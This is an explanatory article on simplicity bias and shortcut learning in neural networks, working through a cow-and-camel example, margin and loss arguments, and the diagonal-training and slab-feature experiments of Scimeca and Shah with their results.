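# Simplicity bias and shortcut learning: how neural networks settle between equally predictive features

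## Networks, features and the question at issue

Artificial neural networks are the programs behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. An automatic procedure called training adjusts them to fit examples, so nobody writes their rules by hand. Simplicity bias and shortcut learning both concern what happens when more than one rule fits the examples. Simplicity bias is the tendency of a trained network to depend on the simplest of several patterns that would each give the right answers on the training data. Shortcut learning is a failure that often follows, in which the network scores well on familiar data by using a pattern that does not hold elsewhere.

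Suppose someone collects a few thousand labelled photographs to build a program that tells cows from camels. Every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A program that uses only the animal's shape can label all the photographs correctly, but so can one that uses only the colour of the ground. The photographs therefore give no reason to prefer either program. The two give different answers only when an animal appears on the other's usual ground, such as a cow on a beach, which the second program would label a camel.

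Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used photographs of cows on pasture and cows on a beach to illustrate the trouble that unfamiliar backgrounds cause. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, added camels and made the example a thought experiment in which most cows stand on pasture and most camels in desert. A program that classifies by the background gets the few exceptions wrong, so the pictures still distinguish that rule from classifying by the animal. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, changed the example so that two completely different classifiers are both perfect on the training data, and one labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would be enough to tell which is right.

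### What a network is and what training does to it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Its building block, the neuron, multiplies each number in its input x by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function σ. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write this as σ(w·x + b), where w is the list of weights. Neurons sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. For a photograph, the first inputs are the brightness values of the pixels. The last output can be a single number, with a positive value meaning "cow" and a negative value meaning "camel".

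Let θ denote all the weights and constants, and f(x; θ) the network's output on photograph x. Designers choose the architecture, meaning the number of layers and how they connect. Once the architecture is fixed, the values in θ determine everything the network does, and training is a search for good values.

The search needs a measure of error, which is the loss. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, give the standard form:

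L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the correct label of the i-th photograph, n is the number of photographs, and ℓ is a penalty for the gap between output and label, such as the squared gap. The loss is one number for the whole training set. It depends only on the outputs and labels, so whether the network based an output on the animal or on the grass does not affect it.

Training usually starts from random weights. For each weight, the computer works out how fast the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and the list of all these slopes is the gradient. One step of gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its slope:

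θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

The learning rate η is a small number that people set by hand before training begins (*An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists*, 2025). After each step, the computer recalculates the slopes and takes another step, often repeating this for a very long time. In practice, each step usually uses a small random batch of examples instead of the full set. This method is usually called mini-batch stochastic gradient descent, or SGD (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026).

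A small version of the cow and camel problem can be worked out by hand. Shape is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, ground is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and the label is +1 for "cow" and −1 for "camel". The network has two weights and outputs w₁ × shape + w₂ × ground, and the penalty is the squared gap between its output and the label. In the training photographs shape, ground and label always agree, so the loss is (1 − w₁ − w₂)². If both weights start at zero, the loss is 1 and its slope is −2 for each weight, so a step with η = 0.1 raises each weight to 0.2 and lowers the loss to 0.36. Further steps bring both weights towards 0.5 and the loss towards zero.

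Any two weights that add up to 1 give a loss of zero. The pair (1, 0) uses only shape, (0, 1) uses only the ground, and the other pairs combine the two. All of them give the same outputs on the training photographs. On a cow standing on sand, the output is w₁ − w₂, which is +1 for the first pair and −1 for the second.

The starting weights determine where on the line training stops. The two slopes are always equal, so every step changes both weights by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. With the same data, loss and step rule, training that starts at (0.8, 0) ends at (0.9, 0.1), and the resulting network labels the cow on sand "cow". Training that starts at (0, 0.8) ends at (0.1, 0.9), and that network labels the same picture "camel".

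Real networks have millions or billions of weights, so a vast number of combinations of weight values fit the data. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit a given training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the training procedure finds.

### Why the usual test does not help

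Developers normally set aside a random part of their data, train the network on the rest, and measure its accuracy on the part they held back. This test data can reveal overfitting, in which a network has merely fitted accidental details of the training pictures. But a network that recognizes cows by the ground beneath them still gets a perfect score, because the held-back photographs come from the same collection and every cow in them also stands on grass.

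In statistical terms, the training and test data come from the same distribution. A distribution shift occurs when the network is used on data from a different one, as when a farmer on the coast starts using the program. Only shifted data can distinguish two rules that agree on everything in the original collection, and only if the shift makes them disagree. Pictures taken in worse light, with all the cows still on grass, might lower the accuracy of both rules without revealing which one the network follows.

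### Core features, shortcuts and spurious correlations

A feature is a property of the input that a network can use to predict the label. In a photo of an animal, the animal's shape and the colour of the ground are both features, and each depends on more than one pixel. The core feature is the one that people intend the network to use and that keeps predicting the label in new conditions. A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. Its link to the label is called a spurious correlation.

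"Spurious" has an older meaning in statistics, where it applies to any correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang use the tides to show how the two meanings differ. The range of the tides varies with the brightness of the night because both depend on the phase of the moon, so each predicts the other although neither causes the other. Of the 287 machine learning papers Bell and Wang reviewed, only 12 used the causal sense. The most common complaint, in 126 papers, was that the correlation would not hold in new data. Arjovsky and colleagues likewise call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past.

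Formal definitions are less settled. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the field still has no unified definition, and some of the disagreement is visible when two features are equally predictive. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a feature as spurious if in training it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, and in later use it carries none. In the cow and camel collection, the shape already determines the label, so the ground adds no information and would not count as spurious under this definition. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) describe the shortcut as the feature that is easier to extract but *less* predictive, which also does not quite fit a tie.

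The definition that Li and colleagues propose works better because it measures how a given trained network behaves. It combines two scores. The first uses pairs of photographs that show the same animal on different ground, so the labels in each pair agree. This score is −1 if the network's answers differ every time and 0 if they agree. The second uses pairs that show different animals on the same ground, so the labels differ. This score is +1 if the network gives the same answer to both photographs every time and 0 otherwise. The shortcut bias is the second score minus the first, divided by two. It equals 1 for a network that relies only on the ground and 0 for one that relies only on the animal. However, the training collection contains no pairs of either sort, so calculating the bias requires new photographs.

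Calling one feature "core" and another a "shortcut" also involves a human judgment that no formula can replace. Suppose a geographer used the same photographs to train a program to recognise terrain, with "cow" as the code word for grassland and "camel" for desert. The ground would then be the core feature and the animal the shortcut, though the data would be identical. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, acknowledge that which solution counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder", even if people often have firm expectations about it.

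### The 2020 account, and inductive bias

That paper introduced the term "shortcut learning". It grouped under that name several failures that researchers had been discussing separately, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it. Geirhos and colleagues defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, and located them within a series of nested sets. The widest set contains every possible rule. Inside it are the rules that fit the training data, and inside those are the rules that also pass a test on similar data. Shortcuts pass that test but fall outside the innermost set, which holds the rules that keep working as intended after a distribution shift.

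Their own illustration was a set of simple images of stars and moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, in the other two corners. A network could therefore sort the images by shape, position or number of white pixels. *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the paper written by three of its authors for The Gradient, concludes that since position and shape are both valid solutions, there is no reason to expect a network to use one rather than the other. That is true of the data, but it is an incomplete account of the network, and the original paper goes on to ask why some solutions are so much easier to learn than others.

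A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit the same data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives an example from outside neural networks. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line, and we fit them with a polynomial that includes high powers of x. Many wiggly curves pass exactly through every point. If we add a penalty to the loss that grows with the power of x, we get the straight line, because it fits as well as any of the curves and has the smallest penalty. The polynomial could still fit a wiggly curve if the data followed one. Wilson calls this a soft bias, in contrast to a hard restriction that would remove the high powers altogether.

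In that example a person wrote the preference into the loss, but neural networks often show preferences that nobody specified. Bartlett and colleagues observe that the training algorithm seems to induce a bias that "breaks the equivalence" among the models that fit the data. Geirhos and colleagues trace inductive bias to the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method. Simplicity bias is one kind of inductive bias. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an inclination towards simpler patterns, such as a background, even when all the features are equally predictive.

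Several of these authors define inductive bias as a set of "assumptions", but the word can mislead. The two-weight network above had an inductive bias, since it labelled the cow on sand one way or the other. That bias consisted only of two starting numbers and a rule for subtracting slopes.

### Two questions

The first question is which of two equally predictive features a network learns to use, and why. The usual answer is the simpler one, but this explains the result only if we can tell which feature is simpler before seeing which one the network uses. The explanation also needs a mechanism, because the loss defined above has no term for simplicity.

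The literature often describes networks as if they made choices. Hermann and colleagues write that during training "models determine which features to rely on", Lee and colleagues write that models typically choose one of the possible explanations, and the article in The Gradient is subtitled "How Neural Networks Love to Cheat". Most of this is probably shorthand, but training does seem to be directed at something, since it lowers the loss from many different starting points. A target, in this sense, is an outcome that a process is directed at and does not merely arrive at. On one view, a process directed at low loss is also directed at whatever feature delivers it, so training that settles on the ground has made the ground its target. On another, training is directed only at low loss, and something mechanical determines which of two equally useful features the network relies on, as the starting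 weights did in the small example.

Philosophers of biology have faced a similar question, because traits also occur together. A heart that pumps blood also makes a thumping noise, and natural selection has preserved both. Philosophers distinguish selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it, and they have argued over what justifies saying that a mindless process selected for the pumping and not for the noise.

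## When two features fit the training data equally well

In the two-weight network that sorts cows from camels, the animal's shape and the ground match in every respect as features. Features of real pictures rarely match so well, and there are three cases to distinguish.

In an *exact tie*, both features give the network the same accuracy and the same loss. In an *accuracy tie*, either feature is enough to label every training example correctly, but one gives a lower loss. In a *near-tie*, one feature is slightly more predictive, for example because one cow in twenty stands on sand.

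Gradient descent updates a network's weights to reduce the loss, not to increase accuracy. If networks rely on colour even when colour and shape match in both loss and accuracy, the cause must be the architecture, the starting weights or the path that training takes. If the two features match only in accuracy, networks may rely on colour because it gives a lower loss.

### Margin

Networks that sort pictures into classes usually train with the log-loss, also known as cross-entropy, instead of the squared gap. For two classes, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, write it as

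ℓ(q) = ln(1 + e^(−q)), with q = y · f(x; θ)

The output margin q is the label y, which is +1 or −1, multiplied by the network's output, so q is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. Accuracy depends only on the sign of q, but the log-loss keeps falling as q grows and never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the network classifies every training example correctly.

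The margin on a whole data set is the smallest q among its examples. Doubling both weights of the cow and camel network doubles this margin without changing any label, so a fair comparison must account for the size of the weights. Lyu and colleagues divide the margin by that size (the square root of the sum of the squared weights, raised to a power in deeper networks) and call the result the normalized margin. For the two-weight network, this is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines margin directly as this distance.

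Suppose the grass and sand are so vivid that the ground takes the values +2 and −2, while shape stays at +1 and −1. A weight of 1 on shape alone labels every photograph correctly, with a margin of 1 and a log-loss of 0.31. The same weight on the ground alone is just as accurate, but the margin is 2 and the log-loss 0.13. If the squares of the two weights must sum to 1, the best choice puts twice as much weight on the ground as on shape, which gives a margin of about 2.24 and a log-loss of 0.10. Weights trained from zero keep this 2-to-1 proportion, because the loss is always twice as steep in the ground weight as in the shape weight. The ground then contributes four times as much to the output as shape, so the network labels a cow on sand "camel".

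With the squared gap, the two features tie exactly on the same photographs. The loss is (1 − w₁ − 2w₂)², which is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, including shape alone at (1, 0) and ground alone at (0, 0.5). Training from zero ends at (0.2, 0.4), where the ground supplies 0.8 of the output and shape only 0.2, so the network again classifies the cow on sand as a camel. The ground dominates only because the loss had a steeper slope along its weight during training. A network's reliance on the ground therefore doesn't show whether using the ground gave a lower loss.

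The starting weights matter less with the log-loss. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier result for linear classifiers: if a linear boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin from any starting weights. For example, when shape and ground are both ±1, the difference between their weights stays constant, as it did with the squared error, but the sum grows without limit, so the ratio of the weights approaches 1.

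Networks that are all 100% accurate can still differ in log-loss, but training a network with hidden layers does not always produce the largest margin. Lyu and colleagues proved that one kind of two-layer network does reach the largest margin when the data are linearly separable and symmetric. They also proved that adding just three data points can make training converge on a flat boundary with a smaller margin than the network could have had. Shah and colleagues found networks that used only the simplest feature, even though combining all the features would have given a larger margin.

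### How close the published ties are

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, analysed a near-exact tie between features. In a simplified version of their data, each class has two equally strong features. Both appear in 80% of the examples, only the first in another 10%, and only the second in the last 10%, so swapping them would change nothing. A network quickly learns one feature for each class, then uses random noise to memorise the training examples that lack it. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training data and 90% on new data. The random starting weights determine which feature it learns for each class, and both are equally likely.

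When two features match in every way, chance determines which one a network comes to rely on, and the result varies between training runs. If nearly every run favors the same feature, that feature must differ from the other in something besides accuracy.

In most published experiments, the two features are matched on accuracy. The experimenters pair each colour with one shape and balance the classes, so that either feature could give a perfect score. They do not usually equalise the margins, and it is hard to see how they could for colour and shape, which affect the pixels in such different ways. The log-loss may therefore be lower for one feature than the other, in which case the training objective itself could have broken the tie. But a larger margin does not guarantee that the network will use a feature. Shah and colleagues proved for one artificial data set that a network comes to rely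 on the simple feature even if that feature has a much smaller margin than the complex one.

When two features are almost equally predictive, relying only on the less predictive one raises a network's training loss, because that feature fails on the exceptions. The network may still rely on it. In one test by Shah and colleagues, networks relied on a simple feature with 95% predictive power and did not use complex features that were perfectly predictive. Hermann and colleagues explain such cases by distinguishing a feature's predictivity from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

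Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, traced one case of shortcut learning to the loss. They gave a linear network an input that always equalled the label, another that agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and 298 inputs of pure noise. After training with the log-loss on 1,000 examples, the network labelled all of them correctly, but it scored below 40% on test data in which the large input agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used the large input to classify the majority and memorised the exceptions using their noise inputs. They proved that this takes smaller weights than relying mainly on the perfect input. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) makes a related argument from the fact that fitting a few exceptions takes smaller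 weights than fitting the whole data set.

Puli and colleagues then proved that a network with the same margin on every example must rely on the perfect input alone. In their vision and language experiments, loss functions that even out the margins reduced shortcut learning. But the proof requires some examples where the large input disagrees with the label. Without them, a network could get equal margins from either input, so evening out the margins would no longer single out the right one.

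The order of the training examples also matters. In image experiments, *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) varied how well texture predicted the label early in training. Networks often failed on pictures with conflicting cues if texture had been highly predictive at that stage, and did better if it had been visible but less reliable. Blurring or otherwise degrading the pictures was not enough to prevent these failures when texture still predicted the label. Later training on pictures full of shortcuts could also quickly erase the benefit of making texture less reliable early on.

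### The data do not name the core feature

The same data can serve two tasks with different core features, as the geographer's use of the cow photographs illustrated. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) call a task underspecified when its data do not determine which features it requires. They point out that a network that recognises birds should rely on shape, but that prioritising colour or texture could make sense for traffic signs or medical images.

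Teney and colleagues measure how underspecified a task is by the share of possible networks that fit both the training data and similar test data but give different answers on shifted data. To find such networks, they train several at once and penalise any two whose outputs respond to the same small changes in the input. Three networks they trained to answer questions about photographs gave identical answers on most of the training and test data but relied on different parts of the picture. They say that choosing which of the three to keep still requires shifted test data, expert knowledge or some other outside guidance.

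Bell and Wang discuss a less obvious case than the cows. A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three hospitals had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The token's position and the prevalence of pneumonia both differed between hospitals. Researchers might object that the token is irrelevant to lungs, that it will not work elsewhere, that no doctor would use it, or that it could harm patients. Some of these objections can be true when others are not. For example, the token might keep predicting pneumonia as long as only those three hospitals used the network, even though it has nothing to do with lungs.

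*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* also defines a spurious feature in terms of later conditions, so the same training data can have different core features depending on where the program is used.

### Training on the diagonal and testing off it

Training data cannot show which of two equally predictive features a network uses, so an experiment needs images in which the features disagree. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021; presented at ICLR 2022) introduced a general test based on this idea. The test is named after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to see how flexibly people change the rule by which they sort cards.

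In a table with a row for each colour and a column for each shape, each cell holds pictures of one combination. The network trains only on the diagonal cells, so the first colour always appears with the first shape and the label 1, the second colour with the second shape and the label 2, and so on. The test uses the whole table. If size is added as a third cue, a small blue triangle might have the size of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the colour of class 3, and the network's answer shows which cue it follows.

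Scimeca and colleagues score the network separately for each cue. With K cues of L values each, the score for cue k is its average agreement with that cue over all the cells:

acc_k(f) = (1/L^K) Σ Pr[f(X) = i_k]

Here i_k is the value of cue k in the cell. If there are three colours and three shapes, and the network always answers by colour, its colour score is 100%. Its answers also match the shape in three of the nine cells, the diagonal ones where colour and shape have the same number, so its shape score is 3/9, or 33.3%. In general, the shape score is 1/L.

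No network can score 100% on both cues, because an answer in an off-diagonal cell can match at most one of them. The two scores therefore add up to at most 1 + 1/L, which is 133.3% with three values. A network can still mix the cues, for example by using colour for some combinations and shape for others. A shape score of 33.3% could also come from random guessing, so only the high colour score shows which cue the network is using.

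The proof can also be stated geometrically. The set of all weight settings that fit the diagonal pictures includes some that make the network always answer by colour and others that make it always answer by shape, but none that do both. Training on the diagonal pictures has to end somewhere in this set, and the test shows where.

### What the networks relied on

Scimeca and colleagues used two data sets, DSprites and UTKFace. DSprites contains computer-drawn shapes in every combination of shape, size, orientation and position. They added four colours, which brought it to 2,949,120 images. UTKFace contains 33,488 photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. Within each data set, they gave every cue the same number of values, three in DSprites and two in UTKFace, and let all other properties vary at random.

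The experiment used three very different architectures: a plain feedforward network, ResNet20 (a 20-layer convolutional network), and a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. Each was trained from ten random starts. On the drawn shapes, colour was by far the dominant cue for all three, with a score near 100%. In the feedforward network and the Vision Transformer, the other cues stayed at 33.3%, the score that follows from relying on colour alone. ResNet20 also made some use of scale, then shape, then orientation. The ranking varied little between starts, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li derived a random choice between matched features.

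On the faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no cue dominated as colour had. These three cues did not fully account for the perfect accuracy on the diagonal, so the networks were probably also using a cue that nobody had labelled. The test is weaker on real photographs because experimenters can balance only the cues they know about. When they left out the top-ranked cue, the others kept their order, with scale now first among the shapes and gender first among the faces.

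Scimeca and colleagues define a solution by its error rate on the diagonal pictures, so the cues are matched in accuracy but not in margin. Recolouring an object changes every pixel in it, while rotating it changes mainly those near its edges, so colour may well have allowed a larger margin than orientation. The experiment establishes a stable preference among equally accurate cues, but it cannot rule out that the loss contributed to that preference.

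### Sizes, basins and paths

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the ranking to differences in simplicity, on the theory that simple functions take up far more of the space of possible weights. To estimate how simple each cue is, they trained ResNet20 networks of different widths on one cue at a time and recorded the smallest network that got its training error below 1%. Even their largest network did not reach this threshold for orientation.

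They also measured each cue's basin of attraction, the region of starting weights from which training produces a network that relies on that cue. They trained a network on the full table with labels for a single cue, so that it had to use that cue. They then shifted its weights by a random amount, retrained it for 50 passes through the data, and recorded how large the shift had to be before the network stopped relying on the cue. Networks first trained on colour returned to colour even after large shifts. Those first trained on shape, scale or orientation increasingly switched to colour as the shifts grew.

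| Cue | Smallest network that learned it | Rank in ResNet20's reliance | Rank by basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | about 1,200 parameters | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | about 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | about 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

All three measures put colour first and orientation last, but they disagree on the order of scale and shape. Scale needs a smaller network and ResNet20 relies on it more, yet shape has the larger basin. Scimeca and colleagues say only that the basins "largely" follow the order of preference. With just four cues, one swapped pair is a real weakness in the evidence. Basin size, at least as this method measures it, does not explain why ResNet20 relied more on scale than on shape. The method explores only the surroundings of networks that already rely on the cue, while ordinary training starts from random weights that may be far from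 all of them.

For the faces, the basins had the same order as the preferences, ethnicity first, then gender, then age, but the shifted networks did not settle on any clear cue within the 50 passes. The flatness of the loss around each solution is also mixed evidence. Among the drawn shapes, the loss rose slowly around networks that relied on colour and steeply around those that relied on orientation. Among the faces, it rose more steeply for gender than for age, although the networks preferred gender.

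The most direct evidence of a tie comes from paths between networks that rely on different cues. Scimeca and colleagues found curved paths between the weights of two such networks along which the loss on the diagonal pictures stayed close to zero, so a network can switch cues with almost no change in its loss. The switch usually happened once and quickly. On the path from colour to orientation, the networks used colour until they were close to the orientation end, and on the path from ethnicity to gender, they used ethnicity for more of the path than gender. This fits the idea that solutions using the preferred cue are more common, although a single curve covers very little of such a high-dimensional space.

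### Later uses of the design

Off-diagonal testing also works outside image classification. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies it to robots that follow language instructions. In training, each task comes with a particular irrelevant visual cue, and the test pairs the task with a different cue. The researchers count both how often the robot succeeds and how often it attempts the task that the cue accompanied in training. The second count distinguishes a robot that follows the cue instead of the instruction from one that carries out tasks poorly.

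Conflicting cues are harder to interpret in photographs than in drawn shapes. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) examines a common test that uses pictures of objects with the texture of something else, such as another animal. One of the two cues often dominates the altered picture, so a network's answer may reflect which cue is still recognisable rather than the one it normally uses. The test also includes only some of the possible labels. If a network's top answer is "rabbit" but the test excludes that label, the best remaining answer may be "cat", and the network then gets credit for recognising a cat's shape.

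Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) later used the diagonal design to test a remedy in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*. They trained sets of 100 networks on the coloured shapes, on UTKFace, and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and classed each network by the cue on which it scored highest. With ordinary training, all 100 networks in each set relied on the same cue: colour for the shapes, ethnicity for UTKFace, and pale skin instead of an oval face for CelebA.

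They then added a term to the loss that was lower when the networks made different predictions on a set of extra pictures from an image generator. The generator had trained only on diagonal examples, but if they stopped its training early enough, it also produced new combinations of features. At best, 11 of the 100 networks moved away from colour, 23 from ethnicity and 9 from pale skin. Real off-diagonal photographs worked better for UTKFace, where up to 38 networks moved away from ethnicity. But in the runs where 11 networks moved away from colour, average accuracy on the original task fell from 100% to about 79%.

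## Experiments in which networks use only the simplest feature

Shah and colleagues trained networks on features built from plain numbers, and the networks came to depend on the simplest feature alone. In one experiment, they did so even though that feature was the least reliable in the data. The definition of each feature determines how simple it is, whereas Scimeca and colleagues had to train networks on colour, shape and other cues to estimate how simple each one was.

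### Linear features and slabs

The simplest feature in these data is a number that lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other. Shah and colleagues call this feature linear because a single threshold at zero separates the classes. A slab feature is also one number, but the classes alternate along its range. In a 3-slab feature, one class occupies the middle and the other lies on both sides, so separating them takes two thresholds. A 5-slab feature takes four, and a 7-slab feature takes six. A feature is simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to get the best possible accuracy from it.

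Each example in the main data set has 50 features. One is linear and the other 49 are 5-slab, and any one of them is enough to label every example correctly. In every feature, neighbouring regions of opposite class are 0.2 apart, so the features also have the same margin, in the sense of the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. A random rotation then mixes the 50 numbers, so that no single input to the network carries the linear feature alone.

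### Scrambling some features and keeping the rest

To find out what a trained network relies on, Shah and colleagues scramble part of the test data. For example, they replace each value of the linear feature with one drawn at random, regardless of the label, and leave the other 49 features unchanged. Like the off-diagonal pictures in the previous section, the scrambled examples contain combinations that never occurred in training. If accuracy falls to chance, but stays the same when they scramble the other 49 features instead, the network relied only on the linear feature.

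Besides accuracy, they report the AUC, here the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the network's outputs rank one class above the other. When the classes are equally common, an AUC of 1.0 means perfect separation and 0.5 means random guessing.

| Data | Simplest feature | Other features | AUC with the simplest scrambled | AUC with all others scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
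| Linear and 5-slab | 1 linear | 49 5-slab | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| 5-slab and 7-slab | 1 5-slab | 49 7-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR pictures | handwritten digit | photograph of a vehicle | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The results in the first two rows cover fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. Networks did not use 5-slab features when a linear one was present, but relied entirely on a 5-slab feature when the alternatives were 7-slabs. So whether networks use a feature depends on how simple it is compared with the others in the data.

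When Shah and colleagues scrambled the complex features, the fully connected networks they examined did not become less confident. The raw outputs stayed essentially the same, although 49 of the 50 features no longer matched the label. Shah and colleagues also tested a network of 2,000 hidden units with one linear feature and 249 complex ones. Scrambling all 249 complex features left the AUC at 1.0, while scrambling the linear one lowered it to 0.5.

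The networks were able to learn the slab features, since networks trained on the same number of examples with the linear feature missing used them and reached 100% accuracy. When the linear feature was present, networks still used only that feature across four activation functions, other optimisers such as Adam, two common methods against overfitting, and starting weights from a tenth to ten times the usual size.

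Changing the network's starting weights had more effect. Shah and colleagues took a network that already labelled everything correctly from 7-slab features and trained it further on data that included a linear feature. It still relied partly on the slabs but also began to use the linear feature. When they started instead from an equal blend of its weights and random ones, further training produced a network that used only the linear feature.

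They also trained networks on data in which every feature was a 5-slab. Different runs then relied on different features, depending on the random starting weights. This result agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's analysis of evenly matched features and suggests that the consistent preference in the other data sets comes from the difference in simplicity.

### Digits joined to vehicles

For a version with pictures, Shah and colleagues joined handwritten digits from MNIST with small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, two standard image collections. Every picture in one class combines a 0 with a car, and every picture in the other combines a 1 with a truck. They trained four well-known image networks on 50,000 of these pictures.

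All four networks relied on the digit. Replacing it with a random digit reduced their accuracy to chance, while replacing the vehicle with a random vehicle had no effect. The same happened with the digits 1 and 4, and with aeroplanes and ships in place of cars and trucks. When the researchers searched for a single small change that would fool a network on many pictures, 99.3% of the change was in the digit.

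These pictures are a less exact test than the slabs. A network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy on new pictures, so the digit was probably slightly more reliable as well as simpler. The digit is also judged simpler only by intuition, because counting the linear pieces of a boundary is hard outside toy data (Paren, 2026, *Sometimes less is more*). And the scrambling test shows only what the outputs depend on. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on these pictures do represent the vehicle half internally.

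### The theorem

Shah and colleagues also proved that a simple kind of network must end up this way. Each example in the proof has d coordinates. The first is linear and equals the label, +1 or −1. The second is a 3-slab: it is 0 when the label is −1, and when the label is +1 it is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The remaining d − 2 coordinates are noise. The network has one hidden layer of k units:

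f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · ReLU(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from coordinate i to unit j, and ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each output weight vⱼ is set at random to +1/√k or −1/√k and stays fixed, so training changes only the weights wᵢⱼ. With high probability, training ends with

|w₁ⱼ| ≈ 2/√k and |w₂ⱼ| = O(1/(√(dk) · log d))

The first expression is the weight on the linear coordinate, and the second is the weight on the slab. The O means "at most some constant times". That bound is close to the size of the random starting weights, so the slab weight hardly changes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the linear weight is larger by a factor of √d, or about 100 when d is 10,000. The network still classifies new examples almost perfectly.

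The value 2/√k follows from the loss used in the proof. This is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − q), which reaches zero once the output margin q is 1. About half the units have a positive output weight, and these end up with a positive weight on the linear coordinate. For an example labelled +1, each of them adds (1/√k) × (2/√k) = 2/k to the output, so k/2 such units add 1 in total. The linear coordinate alone therefore brings the loss to about zero, leaving no error for the slab coordinate to reduce.

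The theorem requires very small starting weights, at least on the order of d² training examples, large batches and only a constant number of training steps. It also holds only for large d. The linear weight is 2/√k times a factor of 1 − c/√(log d), where c is a constant. This factor approaches 1 slowly, since √(log d) is only 3.7 even with a million coordinates. The proof uses the hinge loss, which reaches zero, so it does not cover long training with the log-loss, which never reaches zero. In the data as defined, the linear coordinate also has the wider gap between classes, although Shah and colleagues state that the result holds when the linear margin is much smaller than the slab margin.

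Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, call these data very specialised and prove a similar result for a broader range of datasets. In their data, one coordinate, the linear one, separates the classes with a single threshold, any number of others separate them in more complicated ways, and all the coordinates are independent given the label. They show that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, trained with the log-loss, ends up using only the linear coordinate if training converges and some technical conditions hold.

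Their proof relies on an earlier result that such a network converges to the solution with the largest margin *relative to the size of its weights*. Using the linear coordinate alone achieves that maximum, even though a boundary based on all the features could lie further from the examples. The log-loss can therefore favor a linear feature over slabs that match it in accuracy, because the network needs larger weights to produce the same output from the slabs. In the terms of the previous section, the features are tied in accuracy but not exactly tied. The theorem also requires the linear coordinate to have at least twice the margin of any other, so it doesn't settle what happens when the simple feature has the smaller margin.

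### When the simple feature is less reliable

In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature less predictive than the others. In one example out of ten, the linear feature took a random value between −0.1 and 0.1, unrelated to the label. Guessing gets half of those examples right, so the best possible accuracy from this feature is 95%. The other 49 features were 7-slabs with no noise, and any one of them was enough for 100% accuracy.

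Six fully connected networks were trained on 40,000 examples, each with the best of 180 combinations of training settings. All six relied only on the noisy linear feature and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data. Networks of the same sizes reached about 100% when trained on the slabs alone, so adding the linear feature made them less accurate. In a related test with a smaller training set, half the linear values were uninformative, but networks still relied on that feature and scored about 75%.

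In this experiment, the networks relied on a simpler feature that was right 95% of the time over a more complicated one that was right 100% of the time. This result counts against the view that simplicity only breaks ties between equally predictive features. If that were so, the networks would always use the more accurate feature, however complicated it was.

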